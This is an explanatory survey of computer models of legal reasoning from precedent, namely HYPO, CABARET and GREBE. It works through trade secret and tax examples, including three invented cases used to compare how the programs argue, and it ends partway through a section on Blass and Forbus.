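# Computational Models of Legal Reasoning from Precedent, and Their Use for Aligning Language Models with Cases

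## How courts reason from past cases, and the trade secret example

Computational models of legal reasoning from precedent are computer programs and formal logics that build arguments out of past court decisions. A typical program compares the facts of a new dispute with a case base (a collection of decided cases) and produces the arguments that a lawyer on either side could make. Some models also predict the winner, or work out whether past decisions leave the judge any choice. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) traces the field, known as artificial intelligence and law, to a 1970 proposal by Buchanan and Headrick. Similar questions have recently come up for AI language models. Developers write down principles for how a model should behave, but situations arise that the principles do not settle, and decided examples are one way to fill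 the gap. Courts have long used written rules and decided cases together.

### Following a precedent or distinguishing it

A precedent is a decided case that serves as a reason for deciding a later one. Under the common law doctrine of *stare decisis* (Latin for standing by things decided), courts in England and the United States must follow certain earlier decisions even if they think the earlier judges got the law wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, lower courts must follow the courts above them. Most appeal courts must also follow their own past decisions, though they generally keep a limited power to overrule a decision, which means to end its binding force because it was wrong.

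Philosophers disagree about what could justify this. The obvious argument is that courts should treat like cases alike, which supports giving past decisions some weight. It gives much weaker support to the duty to repeat a decision that the judges believe is mistaken, because one litigant's undeserved defeat is a poor reason to inflict the same on the next litigant.

Only part of a past decision is binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the law of trusts. A trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives it to a recipient who pays nothing and doesn't know about the wrong. The beneficiary sues, and the court orders the recipient to return the property, ruling that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must restore it. The outcome is that this beneficiary won against this recipient. The ruling is a general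 proposition with three conditions, and only the ruling is binding. Lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio. The recipient's good faith was also before the court as a point in her favor, but she still lost.

Judges rarely label the ratio, and even when they formulate one, their exact words do not bind. Later readers have to reconstruct it, and they can disagree about how broadly it applies. In one famous case, a manufacturer was liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. That ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure if made carelessly.

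Now suppose that a later recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but has since pledged the property as security for a loan. All three conditions of the ratio hold, but the court may still distinguish the earlier case, deciding for the recipient because the pledge is a relevant difference. The new ruling must keep the old conditions, add to them, and still give the same result in the old case. The court may not base the distinction on a fact that the old case already contained, such as the recipient's good faith. That would imply that the earlier court had weighed the matter wrongly, and the later court would need the power to overrule it. The court's duty is therefore to follow the earlier case or distinguish it. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart warned in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that the class of differences that might count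 "can never be exhaustively determined".

A lower court may distinguish a decision of the highest court, even though it could never overrule it. This is awkward for the view that a ratio is a rule like those in a statute, because every lower court would then have the power to add exceptions to the rule. In 2005, Lamond proposed instead that a precedent is a judgement that, on the facts before the court, the reasons for the winner outweighed the reasons for the loser. Later courts must treat that judgement as correct and may decide differently only where the facts of the new case change the balance, so distinguishing needs no special explanation.

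Lamond's account has trouble with a court that thinks the earlier court weighed the facts wrongly, since it could call any trivial difference decisive. The reply is that the new fact must itself make the case against the old result stronger than it was on the old facts. If whether a trust was express or implied has no bearing on the result, a court cannot distinguish the precedent on that basis. Alexander argued in 1989 that judges cannot in general make such comparisons. The formal tests of when a precedent binds, developed much later, have to take a position on whether they can.

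If every difference between a new case and a precedent favours the side that won before, that side must win again. This is an argument a fortiori (Latin for "with stronger reason"). Bench-Capon, in *HYPO's Legacy*, a survey of thirty years of case-based programs, uses an example with two competing considerations. American police may search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause and the search is urgent enough to outweigh the privacy that the owner can reasonably expect. If a court has upheld one such search, a later search with more urgency and less privacy at stake is lawful a fortiori. If there was more urgency but also more privacy at stake, each side can argue from the precedent. If there was less urgency and more privacy at stake, the precedent does not help the police.

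### Open texture, and vehicles in the park

Written rules might seem to avoid these troubles. Hart compared two fathers who teach their sons how to behave in church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat. The other takes off his own hat and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy must work out whether it matters which hand his father used, how fast he moved, or where he put the hat. The first boy seems to need only to recognise a hat and a church.

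Hart thought the contrast much weaker than it looks. His illustration, now the standard one, comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) and is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and, around it, a "penumbra of debatable cases" that share some features with the standard case and lack others. Whoever applies the rule to these cases has to decide whether the word covers the facts, because logical deduction cannot settle that question.

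The 1961 chapter calls this feature of general terms their open texture. According to the chapter, fresh choices are needed because, besides the looseness of wording, people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in the situations they did not foresee. The makers of the park rule had decided to exclude cars and buses for the sake of peace and quiet. They had never considered a child's electric toy car, so they had not decided whether to give up a little of the quiet for the child's pleasure, and more careful drafting would not have helped them much.

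Hart thought an official deciding whether the rule covers the toy car should treat the plain case, an ordinary car, like a precedent, and ask whether the toy car resembles it closely enough and in the relevant respects. Applying a rule to an unclear case therefore means comparing cases. But he thought that most of the time a rule's words apply without dispute, and people follow the rule without asking anyone.

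Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, challenged even that settled core. He imagined people wanting to set up a truck in perfect working order in the park as a memorial. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains why this example goes further than roller skates do. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule should keep this one out without asking what the rule was for. If Fuller was right, literal meaning alone does not settle even the easy cases. For a related reason, some later models of precedent represent the purposes behind the law.

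### Where rule-based programs stopped

Many early legal programs applied written rules by deduction, the method that Hart had said would fail in the penumbra. The best known, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), translated a large part of the 1981 Act into the programming language Prolog, as rules with a conclusion and a list of conditions. In simplified form, one rule makes a person a British citizen if the person was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, to a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. To answer a question, the program replaces each term that the Act defines with its conditions, and repeats this until only undefined terms remain. It then prompts the user for information about those terms.

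Dates and places of birth are straightforward, but the Act also uses phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The team chose the simplest solution, which was to assume that the vague term applies and attach it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They knew that rules of thumb drawn from past cases could narrow such terms down, but deliberately left them out. They had chosen this Act partly because it had no case law when they began in the summer of 1983. They also said that they had not addressed the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". The design was sensible for a statute in which most questions concern births and parents, and the program performed acceptably on the limited number of real and hypothetical people they tried.

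But it left the legally difficult part to the user. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, point out that a program of this type treats a condition like being over 65 the same as one like having shown good cause for a late claim. The user must decide both, and two users with similar facts may decide differently. Other builders confined their programs to easy cases, using the distinction between easy and hard cases that Anne Gardner drew in 1987. Gardner's own program analysed how contracts are formed, and when it met a hard question it split its analysis into two branches, one for each answer. Bench-Capon and Visser found the restriction to easy cases unsatisfying because easy cases are difficult to tell from hard ones, and much of what makes legal reasoning distinctive happens in the hard ones.

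These programs also argued only one side. Santosh and colleagues observe that the rule-based language Waterman and Peterson developed in 1980 could justify a conclusion step by step but generated no argument against it. A lawyer with a debatable case needs to know the opponent's best argument as well as her own. One early exception was McCarty's TAXMAN of 1976, which modelled the opposing theories of the majority and the minority in a 1920 American tax case. Past decisions are a natural source of arguments for both sides, since in most areas of law each side has won some of them.

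### Trade secrets, and three invented cases

Much of the work on case-based programs has used American law on the misappropriation of trade secrets, which Bench-Capon outlines. The plaintiff, usually a business, must show that it had a trade secret, meaning that the information was valuable and the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant misappropriated the information, either by using it while knowing it was confidential or by obtaining it through dubious means such as deception or bribery. Defendants typically answer that the information was available from legitimate sources, or that they developed it independently.

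Trade secret law suits this research for several reasons. The term "reasonable efforts" is as open-textured as "vehicle", and *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*, a 1979 Massachusetts case about the manufacture of blind rivets, depended largely on whether the plaintiff's security had been adequate. Cases usually include facts that help each side. American courts also argue closely from the facts of earlier cases, whereas courts in the tradition of continental Europe tend to condense important decisions into general rules. Later work also inherited the subject from earlier programs. HYPO, the most influential of the case-based programs, used trade secret law in the 1980s, and CATO, a teaching program of the 1990s, kept the subject and described its cases with 26 factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts, present or absent in a case, that always favours the same side. *Where Do Legal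 Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) still uses the list, examining three language models for traces of all 26 factors.

Six of those factors are enough to describe three cases on which one can compare the models. All three cases are invented.

**Case A (invented).** An adhesives company keeps a recipe locked away. During talks to sell the business, it reveals the recipe to a possible buyer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement. The talks fail, the buyer brings out a rival adhesive, and the company sues and wins.

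**Case B (invented).** A pump maker guards its drawings, but explains the design to a possible distributor during negotiations. The pump maker has already disclosed the design to two outside workshops, and anyone who buys the pump can learn the design by taking it apart. The distributor starts making pumps. The pump maker sues and loses.

**Case N (invented).** A lock maker restricts access to the drawings of a new mechanism and explains the mechanism to a larger manufacturer while they discuss a licence. The manufacturer signs nothing, but its internal messages show that it knew the mechanism was confidential. Anyone could learn the mechanism by taking a lock apart, though the manufacturer did not do so. The lock maker sues, and no court has decided the case.

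| Factor | Favours | A | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | yes | yes | yes |
| F4: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | yes | no | no |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | yes | yes | yes |
| F10: plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | no | yes | no |
| F16: the information could be learned by reverse engineering | Defendant | no | yes | yes |
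| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | no | no | yes |
| Outcome | | Plaintiff won | Defendant won | Undecided |

Glue, pumps and locks are very different products, which is realistic. Bench-Capon mentions a line of decisions in which courts held that a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn were relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking it. The factors identify how glue, pumps and locks are alike.

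Neither precedent settles N a fortiori. The lock maker will cite A, where a plaintiff with security measures won although it had disclosed its secret in negotiations. The manufacturer will answer that the defendant in A had signed an agreement and that nobody could have reverse-engineered the recipe. The manufacturer will cite B, which shares three factors with N, while A shares only two. But N differs from B in two respects, and both favor the plaintiff. The lock maker told no outsiders, and the manufacturer knew that the mechanism was confidential. The plaintiff would have won a fortiori from A if the manufacturer had also signed an agreement and the mechanism had been impossible to work out from the lock.

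The effect of A on N depends on the court's stated reason as well as the outcome. If the court in A had ruled for the plaintiff because the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, that ratio would not cover N, where nobody signed one. If it had ruled for the plaintiff because the plaintiff took security measures, the ratio would cover N, and the next court would have to follow A or distinguish it. The court could not distinguish A on the ground that the lock maker disclosed its secret in negotiations, since the adhesives company had done the same and won. It could point to the reverse engineering, but competent judges might disagree about whether that is a good enough reason when the manufacturer knew the mechanism was confidential. A program that argues about N therefore needs some way to determine what makes two cases relevantly alike and when a difference between them justifies another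 outcome.

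## HYPO: dimensions and three-step arguments, 1984 to 1991

HYPO treated a fact as relevant to a type of claim if a court had decided a claim of that type and had expressly noted in its opinion that the fact was present or absent. Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, built the program with her doctoral student Kevin Ashley, who had practised law on Wall Street. They published their method of representing cases in 1984, and Ashley's 1988 dissertation became a book in 1990. In *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (1986), Rissland and Ashley described a case base of about a dozen leading cases on software secrets, with about 30 dimensions drawn from law journal articles. According to Bench-Capon, the version in the book had 33 cases and 13 dimensions.

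### The number of outsiders told

A dimension is a scale of facts that runs from the value best for the plaintiff to the value best for the defendant. One of HYPO's dimensions is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed its secret. It applies to a case only if the two companies compete, the plaintiff has confidential information about its product, the defendant gained access to that information, and the plaintiff told some outsiders. A case's position on the scale depends only on the number of outsiders told. The scale runs from 0 to 10,000,000, a limit set in the program. Each dimension also records which direction helps the plaintiff (here, fewer people) and which precedents it applies to.

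In *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* (1970) the plaintiff had disclosed the information to 100 people and lost. In *Data General v. Digital Computer Controls* (1975) the plaintiff had disclosed it to 6,000 people and won, though it had the weaker case by number of people told. Another dimension, the share of those people who had to keep the information confidential, explains the results, because all 6,000 in *Data General* were under nondisclosure agreements. Rissland and Ashley called such a case a conflict example, because it was weak for the plaintiff on one dimension and strong on another, and the court had resolved the conflict in the plaintiff's favour.

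The scale allows comparisons that a yes-or-no feature doesn't. In the invented case B, the pump maker told two outside workshops. On this dimension, a later plaintiff who told one workshop has a slightly stronger case than the pump maker, and one who told fifty has a much weaker case, although factor F10 (disclosure to outsiders) is present in all three. HYPO sets no number at which disclosure starts to hurt the plaintiff, and the parties argue about that from the precedents.

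Few of the other dimensions are scales in this full sense. The security-measures dimension has eight steps, from minimal measures up to nondisclosure agreements with employees, but *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?* (Bench-Capon, 2023) counts ten of the thirteen dimensions as yes-or-no facts. For some of these, only one answer matters. If the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change sides, that helps the plaintiff, but if not, the dimension doesn't apply and the defendant gains nothing.

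### From the facts to the claim lattice

The user enters the facts of the new dispute into a structured form, with slots for details such as the parties, the product and the disclosures. HYPO then checks the prerequisites of each dimension in its library. A dimension applies if the case meets all of its prerequisites, and is a near miss if the case meets only some of them. The program then retrieves every precedent that shares at least one of these applicable or near-miss dimensions.

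Ashley and Rissland's *Compare and Contrast* (1987) works through an example based on *Crown Industries v. Kawneer* (1971). Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and sold it to five shops and other public premises. It had also described the pack to a third party, and a Crown employee had discussed it with Kawneer, which brought out a competing product. Only the dimension covering disclosure to outsiders applied in full. The dimension covering restrictions on those outsiders was a near miss, because none of them had agreed to keep the information secret.

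HYPO arranges the retrieved cases in a claim lattice, a diagram with the new case at the top and the precedents below it, grouped by the dimensions they share with it. One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares every dimension the other shares with the new case, plus at least one more. When Ashley ran HYPO on *USM v. Marson*, the rivet case, *Space Aero v. Darling* shared three dimensions with it and *Automated Systems* shared two. But *Space Aero* lacked at least one of those two, so the precedents were on different branches and neither was more on point.

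The most on-point cases are those nearest the top that do not depend on a near miss to be there. For Crown, these were *Midland-Ross* and an earlier case against a defendant named Yokana, both won by the defendant. *Crown* itself was also in the case base, and the program found it on point to itself. *Data General* was near the top only because of the near miss on restrictions, so Ashley and Rissland classed it as potentially most on point.

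### The three steps, and case N

HYPO uses the lattice to write an argument in three steps. One side cites a precedent, the other side responds, and the first side answers the response. In the Crown example, the program first argued that Kawneer should win because the defendants in *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana* had won where the plaintiffs disclosed their secrets to outsiders. It then replied for Crown that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders and Crown only seven (five, by another count in the same paper), and that the plaintiff in *Data General* had won after telling 6,000. Finally, it answered for Kawneer that the people told in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret.

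The responding side can answer a precedent by showing that it was a stronger case on a dimension both cases share, or by pointing to a dimension that only one of them has. It can also cite a counterexample, a precedent that went the other way and is at least as on point. *Data General* was a looser sort of counterexample, used to show that a plaintiff's claim could survive far more disclosures than Crown had made.

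Only some differences between cases help the side that raises them. Ashley (1988), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, gives the example of a twelve-year-old whose parents won't let him see a film that they let his fifteen-year-old sister see. The parents can cite her age as a distinction. She also has more homework than he does, but citing that wouldn't help them, because it is a better reason to keep her at home than him.

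Case N, the dispute about the lock, shows how the steps work. Suppose the case base holds only A and B, and the dimensions cover all six factors in the table of the three cases. The only factors N shares with A are F1 (disclosure in negotiations) and F6 (security measures). N shares both of these with B, and also F16 (the information could be learned by reverse engineering), so B is more on point.

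HYPO would begin the lock maker's argument by citing A and listing the two shared features. One of them, the disclosure in negotiations, hurts the plaintiff, but citing it adds to the argument's force because the court in A found for the plaintiff despite it.

Arguing for the manufacturer, HYPO would distinguish A because it had a nondisclosure agreement (F4), which N lacks, and because reverse engineering (F16) was impossible in A. The manufacturer's knowledge that the mechanism was confidential (F21) is another difference between N and A, but HYPO would leave it out because it helps the lock maker. HYPO would then cite B as a counterexample that is more on point than A.

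In the last step, the lock maker distinguishes B from N. Disclosure to outside workshops (F10) is present only in B, and the manufacturer's knowledge (F21) only in N. A rebuttal may also show that a weakness is not fatal by citing a case that the plaintiff won despite it. The lock maker can cite A this way for the disclosure in negotiations. For reverse engineering, it would need a case that the plaintiff won although anyone could have taken the product apart, and neither A nor B is such a case.

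HYPO looks for a most on-point case that the opponent cannot answer with a case still more on point. With only two precedents, the lock maker has no such case. The best it can cite is A, which the manufacturer can answer with B. Ashley and Rissland also had the program compare the two sides' most on-point cases as a rough measure of strength. In N the only most on-point case is B, so the measure favours the manufacturer.

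That result is doubtful, because both differences between N and B favour the lock maker. The lattice ranks precedents by the features they share with the new case, and the program considers differences only later, when it distinguishes a precedent.

The ranking also depends on which dimensions the builders included. Bench-Capon's comparison of HYPO with its successor CATO shows that HYPO had no dimension for reverse engineering in general, or for the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential. On the facts in the table, the real HYPO would therefore have found that A and B shared the same features with N, so B would not have been more on point than A. The lock maker would also have lost its best reply to B, which was that the manufacturer knew the information was confidential.

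### Invented cases, and why they disappeared

The program's name comes from the hypothetical, an invented case that a lawyer or judge uses to test a position. Rissland and Ashley took their model from transcripts of oral argument in the United States Supreme Court, where the justices interrupt the lawyers with hypotheticals. *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984) was about a city's display of a nativity scene. One justice asked whether the scene would be illegal as a single, barely visible ornament on a Christmas tree. The justices also asked about replacing the scene with three camels and a star, about religious paintings in a city museum, and about a mass that the Pope had celebrated on federal land in Washington with hundreds of extra police on duty.

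In *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, the studios' lawyer argued that Sony was liable if it sold video recorders knowing that customers would copy protected programmes. A justice tested this along a numerical scale, asking whether it would matter if the owners did not object to the copying of 10 per cent of all programmes, and then 50 per cent. The lawyer said that a single protected programme would be enough for liability. The justice then asked about a maker of photocopiers who knew that some customers made illegal copies, and the lawyer said that, to be consistent, he had to call the maker liable too. The court ruled against the studios because so many programmes could lawfully be copied.

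HYPO had five methods for producing such cases from a given set of facts:

- It could supply the missing facts of a near-miss dimension.
- It could make the case stronger or weaker along a dimension that already applied.
- It could bring in a related dimension, such as one that pulled the other way.
- It could push a value to the end of its range.
- It could move a case towards a precedent with the outcome that the weaker side wanted.

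When HYPO changed a hypothetical, it took the size of the change from a precedent where possible. In one example, the plaintiff, Widget-King, has told its secret to five outsiders. HYPO raises the number to 150, more than the 100 that had been too many in *Midland-Ross*. Widget-King can still rely on *Data General*, so HYPO next puts everyone it told under nondisclosure agreements and raises the number to 6,000, then to 10,000,000. Rissland and Ashley admitted that the program could not recognise that information shared with ten million people is no longer secret, even if they all agree to keep it confidential.

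The same methods show what would change the argument in N. The table uses the factors from the three cases, and its last column gives the precedent the lattice would rank higher.

| Version of N | Shared with A | Shared with B | More on point |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | F1, F6 | F1, F6, F16 | B |
| The manufacturer signs an agreement | F1, F4, F6 | F1, F6, F16 | Neither |
| The manufacturer signs, and nobody can learn the mechanism from the lock | F1, F4, F6 | F1, F6 | A |
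| The lock maker tells fifty outsiders | F1, F6 | F1, F6, F10, F16 | B |

A signed agreement affects A in the same way that a promise of confidentiality affected *Data General* in the Crown example. HYPO suggested a variant in which the outsiders had made that promise, which made *Data General* more on point than *Midland-Ross* and shifted the balance of the argument to Crown. Such a variant can show a company that is still negotiating what to get in writing.

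An early version of HYPO produced a useful hypothetical by accident. It started from a case in which the plaintiff had a strong claim to unique technical knowledge about hardware, and changed the subject of that knowledge to bank accounting. A precedent against protecting knowledge of customers' business now seemed to defeat the claim. The lawyer using the program immediately saw how to distinguish the precedent, which had not involved unique knowledge unavailable elsewhere. Rissland and Ashley then wrote methods to produce such cases on purpose.

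Later programs largely abandoned hypotheticals. Bench-Capon attributes this partly to the replacement of dimensions by factors, which began with CATO. A factor always favours the same side, so the analyst who assigns factors to a case has already decided where on the scale a fact starts to help or hurt. A lawyer therefore can't pose a hypothetical that moves the fact along that scale, and can only imagine an extra factor, to which the opponent can reply that the real case doesn't have it.

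His other explanation is that the field turned from how courts reach decisions to how they justify them. In *California v. Carney* (1985), which concerned a warrantless search of a motor home, the court's opinion states a test for when a vehicle falls under the automobile exception to the warrant requirement. The justices had used hypotheticals in oral argument to work towards that test. A program that models only the opinion leaves out this process.

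Bench-Capon thinks the loss matters most where precedents are few and the relevant features are still unsettled. One of his examples bears directly on N. A plaintiff reveals its secret in negotiations without making clear that it is confidential, and loses. A later plaintiff does make it clear, and its lawyer asks whether the earlier plaintiff would have won if it had done the same. If the court agrees, it has accepted the defendant's knowledge as a new relevant feature. HYPO lacked this feature, and the lock maker needs it. Bench-Capon gives a set of argument patterns into which such questions would fit, but no program that does this.

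Hypotheticals did return for a time as a way to teach law students. *A Process Model of Legal Argument with Hypotheticals*, by Ashley, Lynch and colleagues, describes how a lawyer proposes a test for deciding the case, a judge poses an invented case to show that the test is too broad or too narrow, and the lawyer then defends, narrows, widens or abandons the test. They built part of this model into LARGO, a tutoring program in which students diagram Supreme Court arguments. Bench-Capon found little or nothing further on the subject after 2010.

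### Arguments for both sides, and no verdict

HYPO produces the best arguments it can find for each side and doesn't name a winner. Ashley defended this as faithful to law, because legal rules leave many of their terms undefined, so a court usually can't deduce the answer. He also argued that to understand a decision, a reader needs to know the reasonable arguments the court rejected as well as the one it followed.

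The small number of cases was a practical reason too. A statistical program could treat each case as a point in a space with 13 dimensions and look for the boundary between plaintiffs' wins and defendants' wins. Bench-Capon points out that this would take hundreds or thousands of cases. HYPO had 33, and typically no more than four or five dimensions applied to any of them. Even with enough cases, such a program would not have reasoned the way lawyers do, which was HYPO's purpose.

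These are good reasons for showing both sides but weaker reasons for stopping there, and Ashley himself wanted a program to indicate which side had the stronger argument. On his criteria, an argument is stronger if it cites closely analogous favourable cases, if the opponent has no closer case, and if it has more such cases than the opponent. He accepted that such criteria might not settle a particular dispute. In N they favour the manufacturer but give no weight to its knowledge that the mechanism was confidential. Someone still has to decide how much that knowledge counts against the ease of reverse engineering. A later criticism was that the program could not decide this because it did not represent the purposes behind trade secret law.

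The design also made HYPO hard to test, since it made no predictions to score. Ashley checked its arguments against the courts' opinions in four real cases and judged that it compared favourably with the judges and lawyers. In *Crown*, for instance, the court relied on *Midland-Ross*, which HYPO had picked for the defendant. That is encouraging, but Ashley was assessing his own program, and finding the right precedent among 33 selected cases is much easier than finding it in a law library.

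The program's arguments also ignore the reason the earlier court gave. They rest on the features the precedent shares with the new case, so the lock maker could cite A for its security measures whatever the ratio of A was. This does little harm to an advocate looking for arguments, but a judge needs the ratio to know whether A binds her.

Vague terms also remained a problem. The dimension for disclosures to outsiders applies only if the plaintiff has confidential information, but the parties may disagree about whether the information is confidential. Ashley listed arguments about the meaning of such abstract terms among the extensions that HYPO still needed.

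## CABARET and GREBE: cases that settle vague statutory terms

Two programs from about 1991, CABARET and GREBE, dealt with the vague terms that HYPO had left to the parties. Both applied written rules and used decided cases when a rule's wording did not settle the question. CABARET, which Rissland built with her doctoral student David Skalak, compared cases using HYPO's dimensions. GREBE, which Karl Branting built at the University of Texas, compared the relations between the people, things and events in each case.

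### The home office

American tax law lets some people who work at home deduct part of the cost of the home from their taxable income. *Federal Tax Law-Home Office Deduction Narrowed*, a law review note, describes the requirement that they use that part of the home "exclusively and regularly for business". Taxpayers usually qualify by showing that it is also their principal place of business. Employees must also show that the arrangement is for their employer's convenience.

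The conditions for the home office deduction are easy to write as rules, but the statute did not then define "principal place of business", and it is not obvious where a musician, a professor or a travelling doctor has one. HYPO's trade secret law came mainly from court decisions. As Bench-Capon explains, the home office deduction starts from a statute, so CABARET could concentrate on the meaning of the statute's terms.

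CABARET contained a rule-based reasoner and a HYPO-style case-based reasoner, and neither controlled the other. A controller tracked their results and used a list of heuristics to choose the next step. If one reasoner failed, the controller could try the other. If the rules led to a conclusion, it could check the case base for similar taxpayers with the opposite result. If the facts met every condition of a rule but one, it could look for cases relevant to the missing condition.

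The rules also make case comparison more useful by narrowing it to the disputed term. Suppose a court found that a taxpayer's study was her principal place of business, but refused the deduction because her children played there. Although she lost, her case is good authority on "principal place of business" for a later taxpayer who uses his study only for work. A program that compared the two cases as wholes would treat the children's play as a distinction. Bench-Capon notes that the narrower comparison leaves fewer irrelevant differences to argue about and lets each precedent apply to more cases.

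### Widening and narrowing a rule

Skalak and Rissland's theory of argument distinguishes four strategies, according to whether the rule seems to apply on its wording and whether the arguer wants it to apply.

| | Arguer wants the rule to apply | Arguer wants the rule not to apply |
|---|---|---|
| The facts seem to meet the conditions | Confirm that the rule applies | Discredit the rule, or narrow it |
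| The facts seem to miss a condition | Broaden the rule | Confirm that the rule does not apply |

The arguer's move then depends on the available precedents. To broaden a rule, the arguer looks for a case that seemed to fail the same condition but was decided the way the arguer wants, and stresses the similarities. If the only close cases were decided the other way, the arguer has to distinguish them. To narrow a rule, the arguer cites a case in which the court refused to apply the rule even though its conditions, as worded, were met.

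The strategies can be applied to a dispute that reached a federal appeal court in 1984. David Weissman, a philosophy professor, did about four fifths of his work in a home office because his college gave him only a shared office, where he could not safely leave his materials. On an ordinary reading, a professor's principal place of business is the college, so Weissman needed to broaden the term. His best precedent was *Drucker v. Commissioner* (1983), in which the same court had held that several Metropolitan Opera musicians had their principal place of business at home, in the rooms where they practised. The opera had given them nowhere else to practise.

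The tax authority wanted to confirm that the condition failed. It could cite a 1980 decision in which the Tax Court ruled against a woman who prepared food and kept accounts at home for her hot dog stand, finding that the stand was her principal place of business. It could also distinguish *Drucker*, because the opera had given the musicians no practice space, while the college had given Weissman an office. Weissman answered that nobody could do serious research in that office, which put him in much the same position as the musicians. The appeal court agreed with him.

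Skalak and Rissland also collected patterns of argument that lawyers use and identified which ones a program could build from precedents. These patterns included the straw man, a weak argument that a lawyer attributes to the opponent to refute it, and the make-weight, an argument too weak to win the case alone but worth adding to a stronger one. HYPO always followed the same three steps, so it had little room for choices like these. Bench-Capon credits CABARET with raising the question of strategy, which researchers later studied through dialogue games, formal models of debate with rules about who may say what.

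The tax cases also show how quickly a case base can go out of date. In *Commissioner v. Soliman* (1993), involving an anaesthetist who treated patients in hospitals and did his paperwork at home, the Supreme Court read "principal place of business" narrowly. Many taxpayers lost their deductions, according to the Journal of Accountancy, until a new law in effect widened the term again. A program that kept citing *Drucker* without accounting for *Soliman* could have badly misled a taxpayer. Someone would have had to update its cases after the ruling and its rules after the new law.

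### GREBE and the court's explanation

GREBE dealt with workers' compensation claims in Texas. An employee can claim for an injury suffered in the course of employment, but that phrase is hard to apply to accidents on a journey or during a break. GREBE stored each precedent as a network, with nodes for people, things and events and links for the relations between them. For each legal term the court had applied, the network also recorded the facts the court gave as its reason.

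In an invented example, a driller has an accident on a detour to fetch drinking water for his crew. The court finds that the detour furthered his employer's business, because the crew needed the water for their work and had the same employer. Later a nurse has an accident on her way to collect clean linen for her ward. The networks for the two cases match, even though water and linen have little in common. The nurse corresponds to the driller, the linen to the water, and the ward staff to the crew. If she had been collecting her own groceries, the match would fail, because nobody at the hospital needed them for work.

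*Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (Blass and Forbus, 2023) describes how GREBE combined such matches with rules. The program first derived facts known to be relevant to compensation claims. It then worked backwards from the claim through the rules and mapped precedents onto the new facts. It applied the result of the precedent whose mapping covered the greatest portion of the two cases. That result was usually an intermediate finding, such as that a journey furthered the employer's business, and the program then used the rules to reach the outcome.

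Because each explanation covers a single term, GREBE could use part of a precedent and leave the rest. This would help the lock maker in case N, the undecided trade secret dispute. Suppose the court in case A found that the adhesives company had made reasonable efforts at secrecy because it kept the recipe locked away, and that the buyer had a duty of confidence because it had signed an agreement.

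The first explanation applies to N, where the lock maker restricted access to its drawings. The second doesn't, because the manufacturer signed nothing. The lock maker could take the first finding from A and the second from another case, perhaps one in which the defendant owed a duty because it knew the information was confidential. The two precedents would then support an argument that neither supports alone. HYPO, by contrast, treated A as a single unit, so the missing agreement counted against all of it.

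The manufacturer still has its argument about reverse engineering, which neither explanation mentions. To use it, the manufacturer needs a precedent in which the court gave reverse engineering as a reason for refusing protection. Case B would support the argument if the court gave that reason, but not if it relied only on the disclosure to the two workshops. GREBE's method therefore depends on the court's stated reason, which HYPO ignored.

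### Shared features and shared structure

HYPO and CABARET measured similarity by the relevant features that two cases share. GREBE's measure followed structure mapping, psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of analogy. The theory holds that people draw an analogy by matching the relations in two situations, even though the objects can be quite different. The nurse's case resembles the driller's because of what the errand was for and whom it served.

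A feature list can also describe the nurse's case if it includes a feature such as "the errand served the employer". But people have to think of that feature beforehand and decide whether the nurse's errand has it. Relations can also record connections that a list leaves out. Suppose the manufacturer in N had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the lock maker two years earlier, about a different lock. Read literally, factor F4 (the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement) would be present. A network would link the agreement to the old lock and the disclosure to the new mechanism, so the match with A would correctly fail at that point.

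One weakness of networks is that their relations do not indicate which side they help. HYPO could leave the manufacturer's knowledge out of the manufacturer's argument because its dimensions indicate which side a fact favors. Its scales also ranked a plaintiff who had told a secret to five outsiders as stronger than one who had told fifty. Structure mapping can match the two plaintiffs and detect that the numbers differ, but it cannot determine whose case is stronger without further knowledge, which an a fortiori argument requires.

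### Finding the pattern without factors

Blass and Forbus tried to do without both the list of features and the record of the court's reasons. Their motive was legal as well as practical. A judge may announce that facts of types X, Y and Z together create liability, and a later judge may find liability without Z and say the earlier judge misunderstood the rule. Comparing many decisions might then be a better guide to the rule than any single statement of it.

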